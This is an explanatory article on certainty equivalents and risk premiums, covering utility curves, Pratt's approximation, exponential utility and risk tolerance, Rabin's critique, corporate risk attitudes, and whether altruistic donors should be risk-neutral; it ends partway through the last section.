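# Risk premiums and certainty equivalents: how risk aversion is priced, and whether altruists should have any

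## What a certainty equivalent and a risk premium are

A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person values exactly as much as a given gamble. The risk premium is the gamble's average payoff minus that amount. Economists and decision analysts use the two to put a price on a person's dislike of risk. Both ideas were developed for decisions about money in insurance, investment and business planning. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, now also use them in a dispute over whether someone who wants to help others should value a project less because it is risky.

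Take a ticket that pays $100,000 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Its expected value, meaning the average of the outcomes with each weighted by its probability, is 0.5 × $100,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $50,000. Nobody who holds the ticket will ever receive $50,000. That is just where the average payout would settle if the owner could play again and again. Suppose the owner thinks it over and would sell for $38,000, but not for a dollar less. The certainty equivalent is then $38,000, and

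risk premium = expected value − certainty equivalent = $50,000 − $38,000 = $12,000.

Drużdżel's university lecture slides, *Risk Attitudes and Utility Functions*, give the same formula. The terms vary a little. Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who named decision analysis in the 1960s, writes "certain equivalent", as do McNamee and Celona (2008) in *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, a textbook in Howard's tradition. They prefer to call the premium a "risk penalty", which is arguably a better name, since for most people it is a deduction. The other standard textbook, Clemen and Reilly's *Making Hard Decisions with Decision Tools, 3rd Edition*, has a chapter on attitudes to risk.

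The same definitions apply to losses, but the signs need more care. A homeowner faces a 1% chance of losing $200,000, so the expected value of going uninsured is −$2,000. She would pay up to $2,600 for a policy that covers the whole loss, so a sure loss of $2,600 is as bad to her as the risk. Her certainty equivalent is therefore −$2,600, and her risk premium is −$2,000 − (−$2,600) = $600. The $2,600 is an insurance premium, the price of a policy, and only the $600 above the average loss is a risk premium. That $600 makes it possible to sell insurance at a profit. A company with many thousands of separate policies like hers pays out an average of close to $2,000 per policy, so if its running costs are low enough, some price between $2,000 and $2,600 leaves both sides better off.

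### The curve behind the premium

The usual explanation of why anyone would sell a ticket worth $50,000 on average for $38,000 goes back to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Bernoulli wrote that an item's price is the same for everybody, but its utility is "dependent on the particular circumstances of the person making the estimate" (quoted in Aswath Damodaran's *Risk Aversion*). In Drużdżel's modern version of one of Bernoulli's cases, a pauper holds a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning $20 million and sells it for $9 million. The sale gives up $1 million of expected value, but hardly anyone would call the pauper foolish, because the first $9 million would transform the pauper's life and the next $11 million would add much less.

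A utility function turns this thought into a curve. It assigns a number u(x) to every amount of money x, and a person who follows it picks the gamble with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average of those numbers. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of consistency rules behaves as if they had such a function. The certainty equivalent (CE) of a gamble X is the sure amount with the same utility as the gamble:

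u(CE) = E[u(X)],

where E stands for the expected value of whatever follows it.

We can set the owner's utility of $0 at 0 and of $100,000 at 100. The ticket's expected utility is then 50. Since the owner is indifferent between the ticket and $38,000, the utility of $38,000 must also be 50. The first $38,000 therefore adds 50 units of utility, and the next $62,000 adds another 50. A utility curve that flattens as it rises is called concave.

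Concavity pushes the certainty equivalent below the expected value. The standard diagram, which HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* reproduces, shows why. A straight line joins the two ends of the utility curve, at $0 and $100,000. Halfway along, above $50,000, the line has a height of 50, which is the ticket's expected utility. The curve is higher there, at about 62 if it has the exponential form that decision analysts most often use. It reaches 50 further left, at $38,000, which is the certainty equivalent. The risk premium is the horizontal distance between $38,000 and $50,000. In general, concavity means that u(E[X]) is at least as large as E[u(X)], which equals u(CE). Because more money always has more utility, E[X] must then be at least as large as CE.

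In a textbook example from Macmillan's *14.5 Uncertainty, Risk, and Insurance*, Adam has an even chance of an income of $36,000 or $100,000, which averages $68,000. The textbook's answer, a certainty equivalent of $64,000 and a risk premium of $4,000, fits a utility function equal to the square root of income. With income in thousands of dollars, the square roots of 36 and 100 are 6 and 10, their average is 8, and 8 squared is 64.

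Bernoulli chose a logarithmic curve and applied it to a game that had troubled people who valued gambles by their expected value. The player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each ending adds $1 to the expected value, and there are infinitely many endings, so the expected value is infinite. Yet most people would pay only a few dollars to play. A player with a logarithmic curve and no other money has a certainty equivalent of exactly $4.

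A person can have a risk premium without feeling anxious about risk. The economist David Pannell, in *419. Risk premium* on the blog Pannell Discussions, calls the premium "the psychological cost of putting up with risk", which fits someone who loses sleep over a gamble. But the pauper may sleep perfectly well and still sell his ticket, only because the second ten million matters less to him than the first. A utility function measured from choices doesn't show which reason a person has. The reason makes no difference to the price of a ticket, but it matters a good deal when the outcomes are something other than money, such as lives saved, because it is far from obvious that the second unit is then worth less than the first.

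### Averse, neutral and seeking

The sign of the premium sorts attitudes to risk into three kinds. The selling prices in the table are for the $100,000 ticket.

| Attitude | Shape of the utility function | Example of a lowest selling price | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | Concave (flattens) | $38,000 | $12,000 (positive) |
| Risk-neutral | Straight line | $50,000 | $0 |
| Risk-seeking | Convex (steepens) | $60,000 | −$10,000 (negative) |

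A risk-seeking owner would have to be paid more than the average to part with the gamble, hence the minus sign.

One person can belong in more than one row, since many people insure their house and also buy lottery tickets. According to HET Website, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage tried to explain this in 1948 with a curve that is concave at low incomes, convex in the middle and concave again at the top. Four years later, Harry Markowitz objected that such a curve has odd consequences, such as that the very rich would never take a fair bet. He proposed that people judge changes from their usual income rather than the total.

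How risk-averse people are depends partly on how the question is put to them. In McNamee and Celona's seminars, senior executives from large American companies bid for the right to toss a coin for $200. The expected value is $100, and most of the bids fell between $40 and $60. A bid is not quite a certainty equivalent, since anyone hoping for a bargain offers less than their limit, but the discount is still startling. The executives gave up around half the expected value over $200, while the ticket owner gives up 24% with $100,000 at stake. On the exponential curve that fits the owner, the premium for a $200 toss is about five cents. McNamee and Celona conclude that few people behave consistently when they face risk, and that executives who took this attitude to all their decisions would be very conservative investors. That seems right, and it is a reason to treat a single stated certainty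 equivalent with some suspicion.

### Why the premium is in dollars

Utility numbers have no natural zero or unit. As Drużdżel points out, multiplying a utility function by any positive number, or adding any constant, doesn't change how it ranks gambles. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly use different numbers for the same temperatures. So the 12-point difference between 62 and 50 in the ticket example means nothing by itself, since on another scale it would be 12,000 points, or 0.12. The second derivative of the utility function, which reflects how the curve bends, also depends on the scale, and HET Website gives this as the reason for comparing people by their premiums instead. One person is more risk-averse than another if the first person's premium is at least as large for every gamble.

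The $12,000 is the same whatever the scale. It is in the same units as the outcome, so two business partners can argue about it. One can say that $12,000 is too much to give up on a ticket like this, and the other can reply that there is a mortgage to pay. Economists also have technical coefficients of risk aversion, but, as Pannell remarks, only specialists know what they mean.

The modern definition comes from the statistician John Pratt, in a 1964 paper later reprinted as *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (2013). Pratt's version makes explicit something that the ticket example leaves out, namely what the owner already has. In the notation of *[Paper Note] Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (2024), a reader's summary, a person with assets x who faces a risk z has the premium π that solves

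u(x + E[z] − π) = E[u(x + z)].

The premium depends on x, the person's savings. Someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic curve and $50,000 in savings would sell the ticket for no less than about $36,600, a premium of $13,400. With $1 million in savings, the same curve gives a premium of about $1,200. Pratt thought this pattern was reasonable as well as common. As Richard Zeckhauser and Emmett Keeler report his point, many people would feel that the richer they are, the less they ought to pay to insure against a given risk.

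Pratt's definition also separates two prices that introductory accounts conflate. McNamee and Celona define the certainty equivalent as a minimum selling price, while Drużdżel and Pannell ask what a person would pay to take part. The selling price is the certainty equivalent in the strict sense. It can differ from the buying price because a buyer who loses the toss has also lost the price of the ticket. The saver with $50,000 who would sell the ticket for $36,600 would pay only about $29,300 to buy it.

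### Using it to choose

Once each option has a certainty equivalent, the decision rule is to take the option with the highest one. Suppose the ticket's owner can keep it, sell it for $42,000, or swap it for a less risky ticket that pays $30,000 or $70,000 on a coin toss. Both tickets have an expected value of $50,000, so someone who considered only expected value would be indifferent between them and would turn down the sale. On the owner's exponential curve, the less risky ticket has a certainty equivalent of about $48,000. The ranking is therefore the swap ($48,000), the sale ($42,000), and keeping the original ticket ($38,000).

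The risk premium is also the most the owner should pay to remove the risk. If someone offers to replace the original ticket with its average, a sure $50,000, the owner should pay up to $12,000 for the exchange, because that would leave them with $38,000 for certain, exactly what the ticket was worth to them. Swapping the original ticket for the tamer one only reduces the risk, cutting the premium from $12,000 to $2,000, so that swap is worth up to $10,000.

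Nobody can judge every option by intuition in this way, and a large company cannot ask its president to try. McNamee and Celona suggest asking about a few simple gambles, fitting a curve to the answers, and using the curve to calculate the certainty equivalents of other options. One number, the risk tolerance, is usually enough to determine the curve. They also note that in most practical problems the certainty equivalent is close to the expected value. The risk premium matters when the stakes are large for the person who bears them.

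### The finance sense, and pessimism

In finance, "risk premium" usually means the extra return that investors expect from a risky asset over a safe one, which is a related but different quantity. If safe assets return nothing over the same period, someone who buys the ticket for $38,000 can expect a return of about 32%, all of which is a risk premium in the finance sense. That premium depends on the market price, while the $12,000 depends on one person's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral investor has a personal premium of zero but can still expect to earn the market premium. The market also doesn't offer a premium for every risk that an individual would pay to avoid. Investors who each hold small shares of a thousand unrelated tickets bear almost no risk, and competition among them would push the price of a ticket up toward $50,000, while an owner with nowhere to sell it would still value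 it at $38,000.

Pessimism can look like risk aversion from the outside, but it is a belief about the odds. If an owner asks $38,000 because they believe that heads has only a 38% chance, their expected value and certainty equivalent are both $38,000, so their risk premium is zero. If the pessimist and the risk-averse owner both watch the coin land heads in half of a thousand tosses, the pessimist's price will climb toward $50,000 while the risk-averse owner's stays the same. Decision analysts therefore separate what a person knows, which goes into the probabilities, from what the person wants, which goes into the utility function. A planner who lowers the odds of success "to be safe" and then deducts a risk premium has counted the same risk twice. In McNamee and Celona's experience, people more often make the opposite mistake of thinking they know more than they do and stating ranges that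 are much too narrow. A premium calculated from those ranges will be too small.

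## How the premium is measured and calculated

An exact risk premium depends on the whole utility curve and on every outcome of the gamble. Pratt's 1964 paper gives an approximation that uses only two numbers, one for how spread out the gamble is and one for how sharply the curve bends.

### Pratt's approximation

Take a person with assets x who faces a gamble z with an average payoff of zero. The usual measure of spread is the variance, σ², which is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. Because z averages zero, Pratt's definition of the premium π reduces to u(x − π) = E[u(x + z)]. Pratt's next step, which *[Paper Note] Risk aversion in the small and in the large* reproduces, was to approximate both sides using the curve's slope at x, written u', and the rate at which that slope changes, u'':

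u(x − π) ≈ u(x) − πu'(x)

E[u(x + z)] ≈ u(x) + ½σ²u''(x)

The right-hand side of the second line has no term in u' because the gains and losses in z average out to zero. Setting the two expressions equal gives

π ≈ ½σ² × (−u''(x)/u'(x)).

The ratio in brackets is Pratt's measure of local risk aversion. Rescaling the utility function multiplies u' and u'' by the same number, so it leaves the ratio alone. Decision analysts usually turn the ratio upside down and call the result the risk tolerance, R = −u'/u''. This is an amount of money, and the larger it is, the less the person minds risk. The formula becomes

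risk premium ≈ σ²/(2R).

The variance grows with the square of the stakes, so doubling every payoff roughly quadruples the premium but only doubles the expected value. A gamble a hundredth of the size has a premium about a ten-thousandth as large, which is why it can make sense to insure a house but not a phone.

Few planners know a project's variance, but many can give a range. McNamee and Celona suggest estimating the variance by squaring the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles and dividing by 6.6, which is right for a bell-shaped (normal) distribution and roughly right for many others. Suppose a company thinks a project has a 10% chance of losing more than $2 million and a 10% chance of making more than $8 million. The range is $10 million wide, so the variance is about 15 (in millions of dollars squared). If the company's R is $50 million, the premium is about 15/(2 × 50) million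 dollars, or $150,000.

### Exponential utility

On most utility curves R changes with wealth. It is the same everywhere on the exponential curve,

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/R),

and this is the only risk-averse curve, up to a change of scale, for which that holds. The certainty equivalent then has an exact formula, CE = −R ln E[exp(−X/R)], where ln is the natural logarithm. For the ticket that pays $100,000 or nothing on a coin toss, the variance is $50,000 squared, and the two methods give these results:

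| Risk tolerance R | Exact certainty equivalent | Exact premium | Premium from σ²/(2R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $48,750 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| $100,000 | about $38,000 | about $12,000 | $12,500 |
| $20,000 | about $13,700 | about $36,300 | $62,500 |

The owner who would sell for $38,000 therefore has an R of about $100,000. Pratt's approximation fails in the bottom row, where a premium of $62,500 would make the certainty equivalent −$12,500, meaning the owner would pay to get rid of a ticket that cannot lose money. It fails because a typical deviation from the mean, $50,000, is two and a half times R, and the approximation leaves out terms that become large at that distance. The exact formula still gives a sensible number, but its accuracy depends on how well the exponential curve describes the owner's preferences. McNamee and Celona trust that curve as long as no outcome is much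 larger than R. Beyond that, they advise looking at the whole range of outcomes rather than relying on a formula.

Premiums also grow faster than the stakes when the gamble is too large for the shortcut. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, give the example of someone who would pay $130 to insure against a 10% chance of losing $1,000. They expect many such people would pay more than $260 to insure against the same chance of losing $2,000. An exponential curve with an R of about $1,750 fits the first figure and gives about $339 for the second.

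### Finding a person's risk tolerance

A common way to find R is to ask about a coin toss that wins Y or loses half of Y. With Y at $100, most people with some savings would accept. The analyst raises Y until the person is just willing to play, and takes that Y as an estimate of R. Under exponential utility the exact answer solves

½exp(−Y/R) + ½exp(Y/(2R)) = 1,

which gives Y = 0.962R. The ticket's owner should accept a toss that wins $96,000 or loses $48,000, and refuse anything much larger. Treating Y as if it were R is an error of 4%, which is small beside the vagueness of most people's answers.

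In another version from McNamee and Celona, a friend with a new business offers to double your money, and you judge the chance of getting paid to be three in four. The most you would invest is again roughly R. The exact figure is about 1.10R, so this question overstates R by about 10%, while the coin toss understates it slightly. If someone's two answers differ by much more than that, either they haven't settled on an attitude to risk or their utility curve isn't exponential.

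The more direct method is to name a gamble and ask for its certainty equivalent, but this has a known bias. According to Drużdżel, it makes people look more risk-averse about gains and more risk-seeking about losses. The analyst can instead fix the sure sum and ask what probability of winning would make the gamble equally good, but people distort probabilities near 0 and 1 and give special weight to certainty. The McCord–de Neufville procedure avoids the effect of certainty by asking people to compare two gambles. Suppose the owner of a ticket with an even chance of $100,000 or nothing would sell it for $38,000, which implies that $38,000 has half the utility of $100,000. To check this, the analyst asks what chance of $100,000 would be as good as an even chance of $38,000, with nothing as the alternative in both cases. If the answer is 25%, then half the utility of $38,000 equals a quarter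 of the utility of $100,000, which agrees with the selling price. A different answer would suggest that certainty had distorted the price.

Negative numbers can also distort people's answers. McNamee and Celona find that people become unduly alarmed by any negative number, however small, which puts a kink in the utility curve at zero. They suggest combining the gamble with a sure gain, so that the zero falls somewhere else, and asking again.

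An analyst often doesn't need an accurate R. The president of Positronics, the example company in McNamee and Celona's textbook, estimated R by several methods and got considerably different answers, including about $1 million from one fitted curve. The analysts then recalculated the best bid for a contract over a wide range of tolerances. A bid of $500,000 was best for every R above about $120,000, so the president didn't need an exact figure. Drużdżel also recommends working backwards from the decision. If someone offers the ticket's owner $42,000, selling and keeping are equally good at an R of about $154,000. The owner should therefore keep the ticket if they would accept a coin toss that wins $148,000 or loses $74,000, and sell it otherwise.

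### The delta property

With exponential utility, adding a fixed amount to every outcome of a gamble raises its certainty equivalent by exactly that amount. Howard called this the delta property. It follows from the exact formula, because adding d to every outcome multiplies exp(−X/R) by the constant exp(−d/R), and taking the logarithm and multiplying by −R turns that constant into +d. If the $100,000 ticket came with a guaranteed $10,000, its owner would want $48,000 for it instead of $38,000.

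This property fails for almost every other utility curve. Suppose someone with logarithmic utility and wealth of 100 owns a ticket that pays 100 or 0 on a coin toss. The owner will end with 200 or 100, which is as good as having √(200 × 100) = 141.4 for certain, so the ticket's certainty equivalent (its selling price) is 41.4. If the ticket paid 100 more in both outcomes, its certainty equivalent would rise to 144.9, an increase of 103.5. The extra 3.5 is the fall in the premium as the owner gets richer.

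The same person, with wealth of 100 and no ticket, should pay no more than 38.2 to buy one, because a buyer who loses the toss also loses the price paid. Paying a price subtracts a sure sum from every outcome. Under the delta property, this lowers the certainty equivalent by the same sum, so the buying and selling prices are equal. *Risk Attitudes, Buying and Selling Price for a Lottery and Simple Strategies* (Lewandowski, 2013) characterises constant risk aversion in terms of these two prices.

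In experiments, people often demand far more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. Changes in wealth could explain part of this gap, but the effect is tiny for ordinary stakes if wealth means everything a person owns. *Buying and selling price for risky lotteries* shows that large gaps can arise within expected utility theory if "wealth" means only the money someone has set aside for gambling.

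The delta property saves analysts a lot of work. They can ignore the client's wealth, and they can value unrelated gambles separately and add up the certainty equivalents. They can also calculate the most a client should pay for a piece of information by subtracting the value of the decision without it from the value with it. With other utility curves, McNamee and Celona explain, they have to try one price after another until the two options are equally valuable. The property is somewhat unrealistic, because a person with a constant R would pay as much to avoid a given risk after inheriting a fortune as before. This hardly matters for a decision that is small relative to the client's wealth, and an analyst can always ask for a new R after the inheritance.

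### Why R should not come from small bets

An R estimated from small gambles can imply implausible choices about larger ones. For the executives who bid $40 to $60 for a $200 coin toss, a certainty equivalent of $60 implies an R of about $111. On an exponential curve with that R, a loss of $77 has a utility of −1, and every gain has a utility below 1. An executive with that curve would have to refuse a coin toss that lost $77 or won a billion dollars.

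Choosing a different utility curve doesn't help much. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) describes the consequences of a theorem that holds for every concave utility function over wealth, and its companion paper, *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, gives the full proof. The theorem implies that someone who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. Someone who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $101 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $10,000, however large the possible gain.

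To see where these numbers come from, suppose a person turns down a coin toss that would either lose them $10 or win them $11. The next $11 is then worth no more to them than the last $10, so each of the next 11 dollars is worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as each of the last 10. Because the utility curve is concave, the dollar at the top of this $21 range is worth at most 10/11 as much as the dollar at the bottom. If the person would still refuse the bet when $21 richer, the value of a dollar falls by the same factor again. Forty-eight such steps cover about $1,000, and 10/11 multiplied by itself 48 times is about 0.01. An extra dollar would therefore be worth about a hundred times less to this person after a $1,000 windfall, which is implausible because $1,000 doesn't change anyone's life that much.

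Rabin's theorem assumes that a person refuses a small bet over a range of wealth, but the range can be limited. In one of his examples, a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever their lifetime wealth is below $350,000, and their utility may be linear above that. Starting from $340,000, this person would still refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. Exponential utility always meets the theorem's condition because, by the delta property, a bet refused at one level of wealth is refused at every level.

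Rabin concludes that loss aversion and the habit of judging each bet by itself explain most aversion to modest risks better than a curved utility function, which he considers the wrong explanation. Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more sharply than an equal gain. The economist Paul Samuelson had a colleague who refused an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Together, the hundred bets gain $5,000 on average and have only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money, and Rabin thinks refusing them would be clearly unreasonable.

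This criticism seems decisive against expected utility as a description of how people treat small gambles, at least where utility depends on total wealth. Decision analysts can accept it, because their aim is to help people choose well. With an R of $100,000, the premium for the $100-or-$110 bet is about five and a half cents, while the average gain is $5, so the ticket's owner should take the bet. An owner who dislikes losing $100 may still want to refuse, and analysts would then ask them to reconsider in view of all the other small risks in a lifetime. The questions used to find R should therefore involve sums large enough to affect how a person lives. Some theorists would rather change the decision rule than overrule the person, for instance by giving extra weight to worse outcomes.

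### Companies and their shareholders

A company has no feelings about risk, but somebody has to decide how much it should give up to avoid one. In the mid-1970s Howard questioned the top managers of three large oil and chemical companies. The tolerances in this table come from those assessments, as Bickel (2006), in *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion*, and McNamee and Celona report them:

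| Company | Risk tolerance R | Net income | Book value of equity | Market value of equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150 million | $120 million | $1 billion | $940 million |
| B | $1 billion | $700 million | $6.5 billion | $4.6 billion |
| C | $2 billion | $1.9 billion | $12 billion | $9.9 billion |

As a starting point for R, Howard suggested one-sixth of book equity (the shareholders' stake as recorded in the accounts). McNamee and Celona added another starting point, one-fifth of market value, and mentioned a rule that sets R about equal to net income. A later study of oil exploration proposed a quarter of the annual exploration budget as the R for an exploration unit rather than a whole company.

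The rules based on book and market value roughly agreed in the 1970s because these companies' shares traded below book value. By 2005, ExxonMobil's market value was more than three times its book value. Bickel calculates that the company's risk tolerance, R, was $0.24 billion when set at a quarter of exploration spending, $18.5 billion at a sixth of book equity, and $70.4 billion at a fifth of market value. For a project with normally distributed returns and a standard deviation of $1 billion, those tolerances imply premiums of about $2.1 billion, $27 million and $7 million, so the choice of rule could easily decide whether the company went ahead.

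Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, argues that all these tolerances are too low if managers are supposed to act for the shareholders. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of a company bears only that fraction of each gain or loss. The variance of her share is s²σ², so her premium is s²σ²/(2R). Dividing by s gives the premium she would want the whole company to use, sσ²/(2R), which is the premium of a company with a risk tolerance of R/s. Smith's example is a shareholder with an R of $100,000 and $10,000 invested in a company worth $10 billion. She owns a millionth of the company, so she would want it to use a risk tolerance of $100 billion.

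Suppose a million shareholders like her own the whole company in equal shares, and the company considers a gamble with a standard deviation of $1 billion. Each shareholder bears a standard deviation of $1,000 and would give up $5 to avoid it, for a total of $5 million. Under the one-fifth rule, the company's R would be $2 billion, and it would give up $250 million to avoid the same gamble. The shareholders' own aversion to risk doesn't account for the extra $245 million.

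Smith concludes that a company whose shareholders each have no more than 5% of their wealth in it should have an R at least as large as its market value. An R of only a sixth of that value would suit someone, such as a manager, whose own R is a sixth of their wealth and who has all of that wealth in the company. Smith thinks most managers try to serve the shareholders but take the same narrow view of losses that Rabin describes. The argument covers only risks that are independent of the rest of the economy. A recession hits a shareholder's job and other investments at the same time, and spreading the ownership of one company more widely doesn't reduce that risk.

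Bickel accepts that shareholders should be neutral about independent risks, but asks whether risk creates costs that the usual project analysis leaves out. If it does, a low R could be a convenient way to include them. The threat of bankruptcy is an obvious source of such costs, since it drives away customers and suppliers long before a company fails. In Bickel's main example, financial distress would cost a company 20% of its value, which justifies an R of 5.6 times the company's value, close to neutrality. The expense of raising outside money when cash runs short doesn't justify Howard's numbers either, since for a typical bond issue it implies an R of almost 15 times the market value of the company's equity.

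Paying managers has a larger effect. Shareholders cannot watch everything a chief executive does, so they tie some of the executive's pay to results. A risk-averse executive wants compensation for the uncertainty, and the shareholders bear that cost. In Bickel's model, the company should then act as if its R were the executive's own R divided by the executive's share of the gains and losses. An executive with an R of $10 million who gains or loses $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholder value would give the company an R of about $3 billion. For oil, drug and chemical companies, Bickel finds that some values of R fall below a fifth of market value, while others are around five times market value. These results give the one-fifth rule some support, but a sixth of book equity is defensible only in extreme cases. The estimates depend heavily on how risk-averse chief executives are and how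 much of their wealth is in company stock, neither of which Bickel could determine precisely.

On this view, a company's R reflects costs that somebody actually bears. An analyst who has already subtracted the expected cost of bankruptcy or of executive pay from a project's value should raise R accordingly, to avoid counting the same risk twice. Even with the low tolerances he recommended, Howard found that attitude to risk was a practical concern in only 5% to 10% of business decision analyses. With Smith's larger tolerances, it would matter even less often.

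## Whether altruists should be risk-neutral: money, goodness and the difference one makes

Smith's shareholder wants her company to be almost risk-neutral because she bears only a small share of each gain or loss. A donor to a large cause is in much the same position, so effective altruists often conclude that people who give their money away should demand almost no risk premium. Whether they are right depends on which risk the donor is averse to. It may be risk in the amount of money there is to give, in how good the world turns out to be, or in how much good the donor's own gifts do, and an argument for neutrality about the first can fail for the other two.

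### Money

If the good a cause does grows with the logarithm of its funding, every doubling of its budget adds the same amount of good. Suppose such a cause has $100 million and a donor has an even chance of adding $1 million. The certainty equivalent, in millions of dollars, is √(100 × 101) − 100, or about $498,760, so the risk premium is about $1,240. For someone with the same logarithmic curve who has $100,000 to live on and would keep the winnings, the premium on the same gamble is about $268,000. It is much larger because $1 million would multiply that person's wealth by eleven but add only 1% to the cause's budget.

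Tomasik (2013), in an essay on when altruists should avoid financial risk, draws practical conclusions from this. Altruists can take risky careers that other people avoid, and collect the extra expected pay. They can hold riskier investments than most people would. And they should give everything to the one charity with the highest expected value, since splitting a gift moves some of the money to a charity that is expected to do less with it.

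Tomasik's advice for small start-up charities is the opposite. Whether such a project survives depends on its first money, and its first few employees are often much better than the ones it could hire later. If a charity has $100,000 from everyone else and one donor has an even chance of giving it $1 million, the premium is $268,000 again, because the charity starts with $100,000, as the person in the earlier example did. Very large donors face a similar limit. Tomasik guesses that $1 billion is worth at most 300 to 500 times as much as $1 million, because hundreds of excellent charities are hard to find. On those figures, a one-in-a-thousand chance of having $1 billion to give does at most half as much good on average as a sure $1 million, although the expected sums are equal.

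Even a donor who supplies 1% of a cause's money can face a large premium if the other donors get rich and poor at the same time as they do. Suppose the cause will have $140 million if the stock market booms and $60 million if it crashes, with even odds, and the donor's $1 million arrives only in a boom. The gamble is worth a sure gift of only about $300,000, and the premium rises from $1,240 to about $200,000. If the money arrived only in a crash, the gamble would be worth about $698,000, and the donor should prefer it to a sure $500,000. Tomasik credits this point to Paul Christiano and cites Yale, where donations fell by 28% in 2008–2009 while the market fell by 38%. He doubts that the effect is huge, because the value of an extra dollar falls much more slowly for a charity than for a person.

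The effect may be larger now that so much of the money comes from one industry. Lewars (2026), in *Most donors get risk wrong*, points out that many prospective donors hold most of their wealth in a single AI company, often the same one that the biggest funders in effective altruism depend on. If AI shares crash, the movement will lose most of its funding, and a dollar will do the most good when few donors have money to give. Lewars also reports that the charity evaluator GiveWell has lowered its funding bar from 8 to 6 times its benchmark because more money is available. Its marginal grant now does about a quarter less good than before, so returns diminish noticeably even in global health. An engineer who plans to give away a fortune in AI stock therefore has a good altruistic reason to sell some of it, even if they are a small donor.

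### Goodness

All the donors so far maximise expected good. They have risk premiums only because extra money does less and less good. Whether anyone should accept less expected good to make the amount of good more certain is a separate question, and we can't answer it by pointing to diminishing returns to money.

Tomasik writes that sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one. This is a claim about how good outcomes are. It doesn't settle how to rank gambles, such as whether a 10% chance of sparing ten is exactly as good as sparing one for certain. The two questions are easy to confuse because, as *Lessons from economics* explains, economists use "utility" both for a person's wellbeing and for the value of a function that represents the person's preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency rules guarantee only the second kind of utility. Someone can agree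 that ten animals matter ten times as much as one and still rank gambles by the expected square root of the number spared, without breaking any of the rules.

Neutrality about goodness requires the further premise that the best gamble is the one with the highest expected good, which the philosopher John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis. *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (Broome 1992) defends it using a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi assumed that if one gamble is better for each person, it is better overall, and showed that overall utility is then a sum of individual utilities. But each person's utility might still be a nonlinear function of their good. Broome therefore adds the assumption that the good in a life is made up of the good at its various times. The numbers that rank gambles then also determine how one person's good weighs against another's,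 and how good today weighs against good next year. A measure of goodness is meant to weigh goods in this way, so it is natural to treat these numbers as that measure. Someone who thinks a life is more than the sum of its benefits at different times, perhaps because it matters whether the life gets better or worse, can reject this assumption about time.

Snowden (2019) argues in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that people choosing between gambles with the welfare of others should be risk-neutral and maximise expected welfare, whatever they may do with their own lives.

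An example shows why this is attractive. A flood threatens all 200 people on an island. One plan has a 50% chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. The other is certain to save 51 people, chosen by lot. Ignoring the rest of the world for now, a planner who values outcomes by the square root of the number saved gives the first plan a certainty equivalent of 50 lives, half its expected value, and so picks the second. This cuts every islander's chance of survival from 50% to 25.5%. All 200 would object, however cautious they are, because each would prefer a larger chance of living to a smaller one. Naming the 51 in advance would win their support, but if it makes no difference to goodness which 51 people live, saving a named group is only as good as saving a group chosen by lot, and the lottery is worse for everyone than the first plan.

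A defender of the cautious planner can reply that each islander considers only their own chances, while the planner is responsible for the outcome, and there is a one-in-two chance that everyone dies. The end of the community may be a loss beyond the 200 deaths. If so, that loss belongs in the measure of goodness, and a planner who maximises expected goodness will already take it into account. A planner who wants a risk premium on top of that makes everyone's prospects worse, and it is hard to say who benefits.

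Snowden's rule looks weaker when the people affected dislike risk themselves. A patient might have to choose between ten more good years for certain and a treatment with equal chances of giving 22 years or none. Many patients would take the ten years. Some of them value the later years less, which again belongs in the measure of goodness. Others may value all the years equally and still refuse the gamble. A doctor who maximised expected welfare would have to choose it for them anyway, which seems disrespectful. A donor who defers to such patients will apply a risk premium, but it reflects the patients' risk aversion rather than the donor's. Lara Buchak defends a decision rule that permits caution about goodness itself, and she considers what such attitudes imply for donors in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*.

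For most gifts this dispute has almost no practical effect, because the rest of the world is so large. If the planner applies the square root to the number of people alive everywhere, about 8 billion, instead of the number saved on the island, the premium for the first plan falls from 50 lives to less than a millionth of a life by Pratt's formula. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, gets a similar result without choosing a utility function. He uses stochastic dominance: one gamble dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness, and more likely to reach some level. When people are uncertain enough about how much good the world contains regardless of their choice, he shows, the option with the higher expected value often dominates its rivals. A donor who is averse to risk in how good the world turns out should therefore treat an ordinary charitable gift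 almost exactly as a risk-neutral donor would. Extinction is an exception, because it would decide how nearly everything else turns out.

### The difference one makes

Many donors nevertheless act as if they would give up a lot of expected good to avoid risk. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024) describes two such donors. Mustafa has $1,000 to give to a charity that distributes bednets against malaria or one that treats children for worms. He thinks the bednets are slightly better in expectation, but he gives each charity a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run, so he wants to split the money. Evie accepts that preventing human extinction does the most expected good, but her $1,000 might have only a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of making the difference, so she prefers to fund global health.

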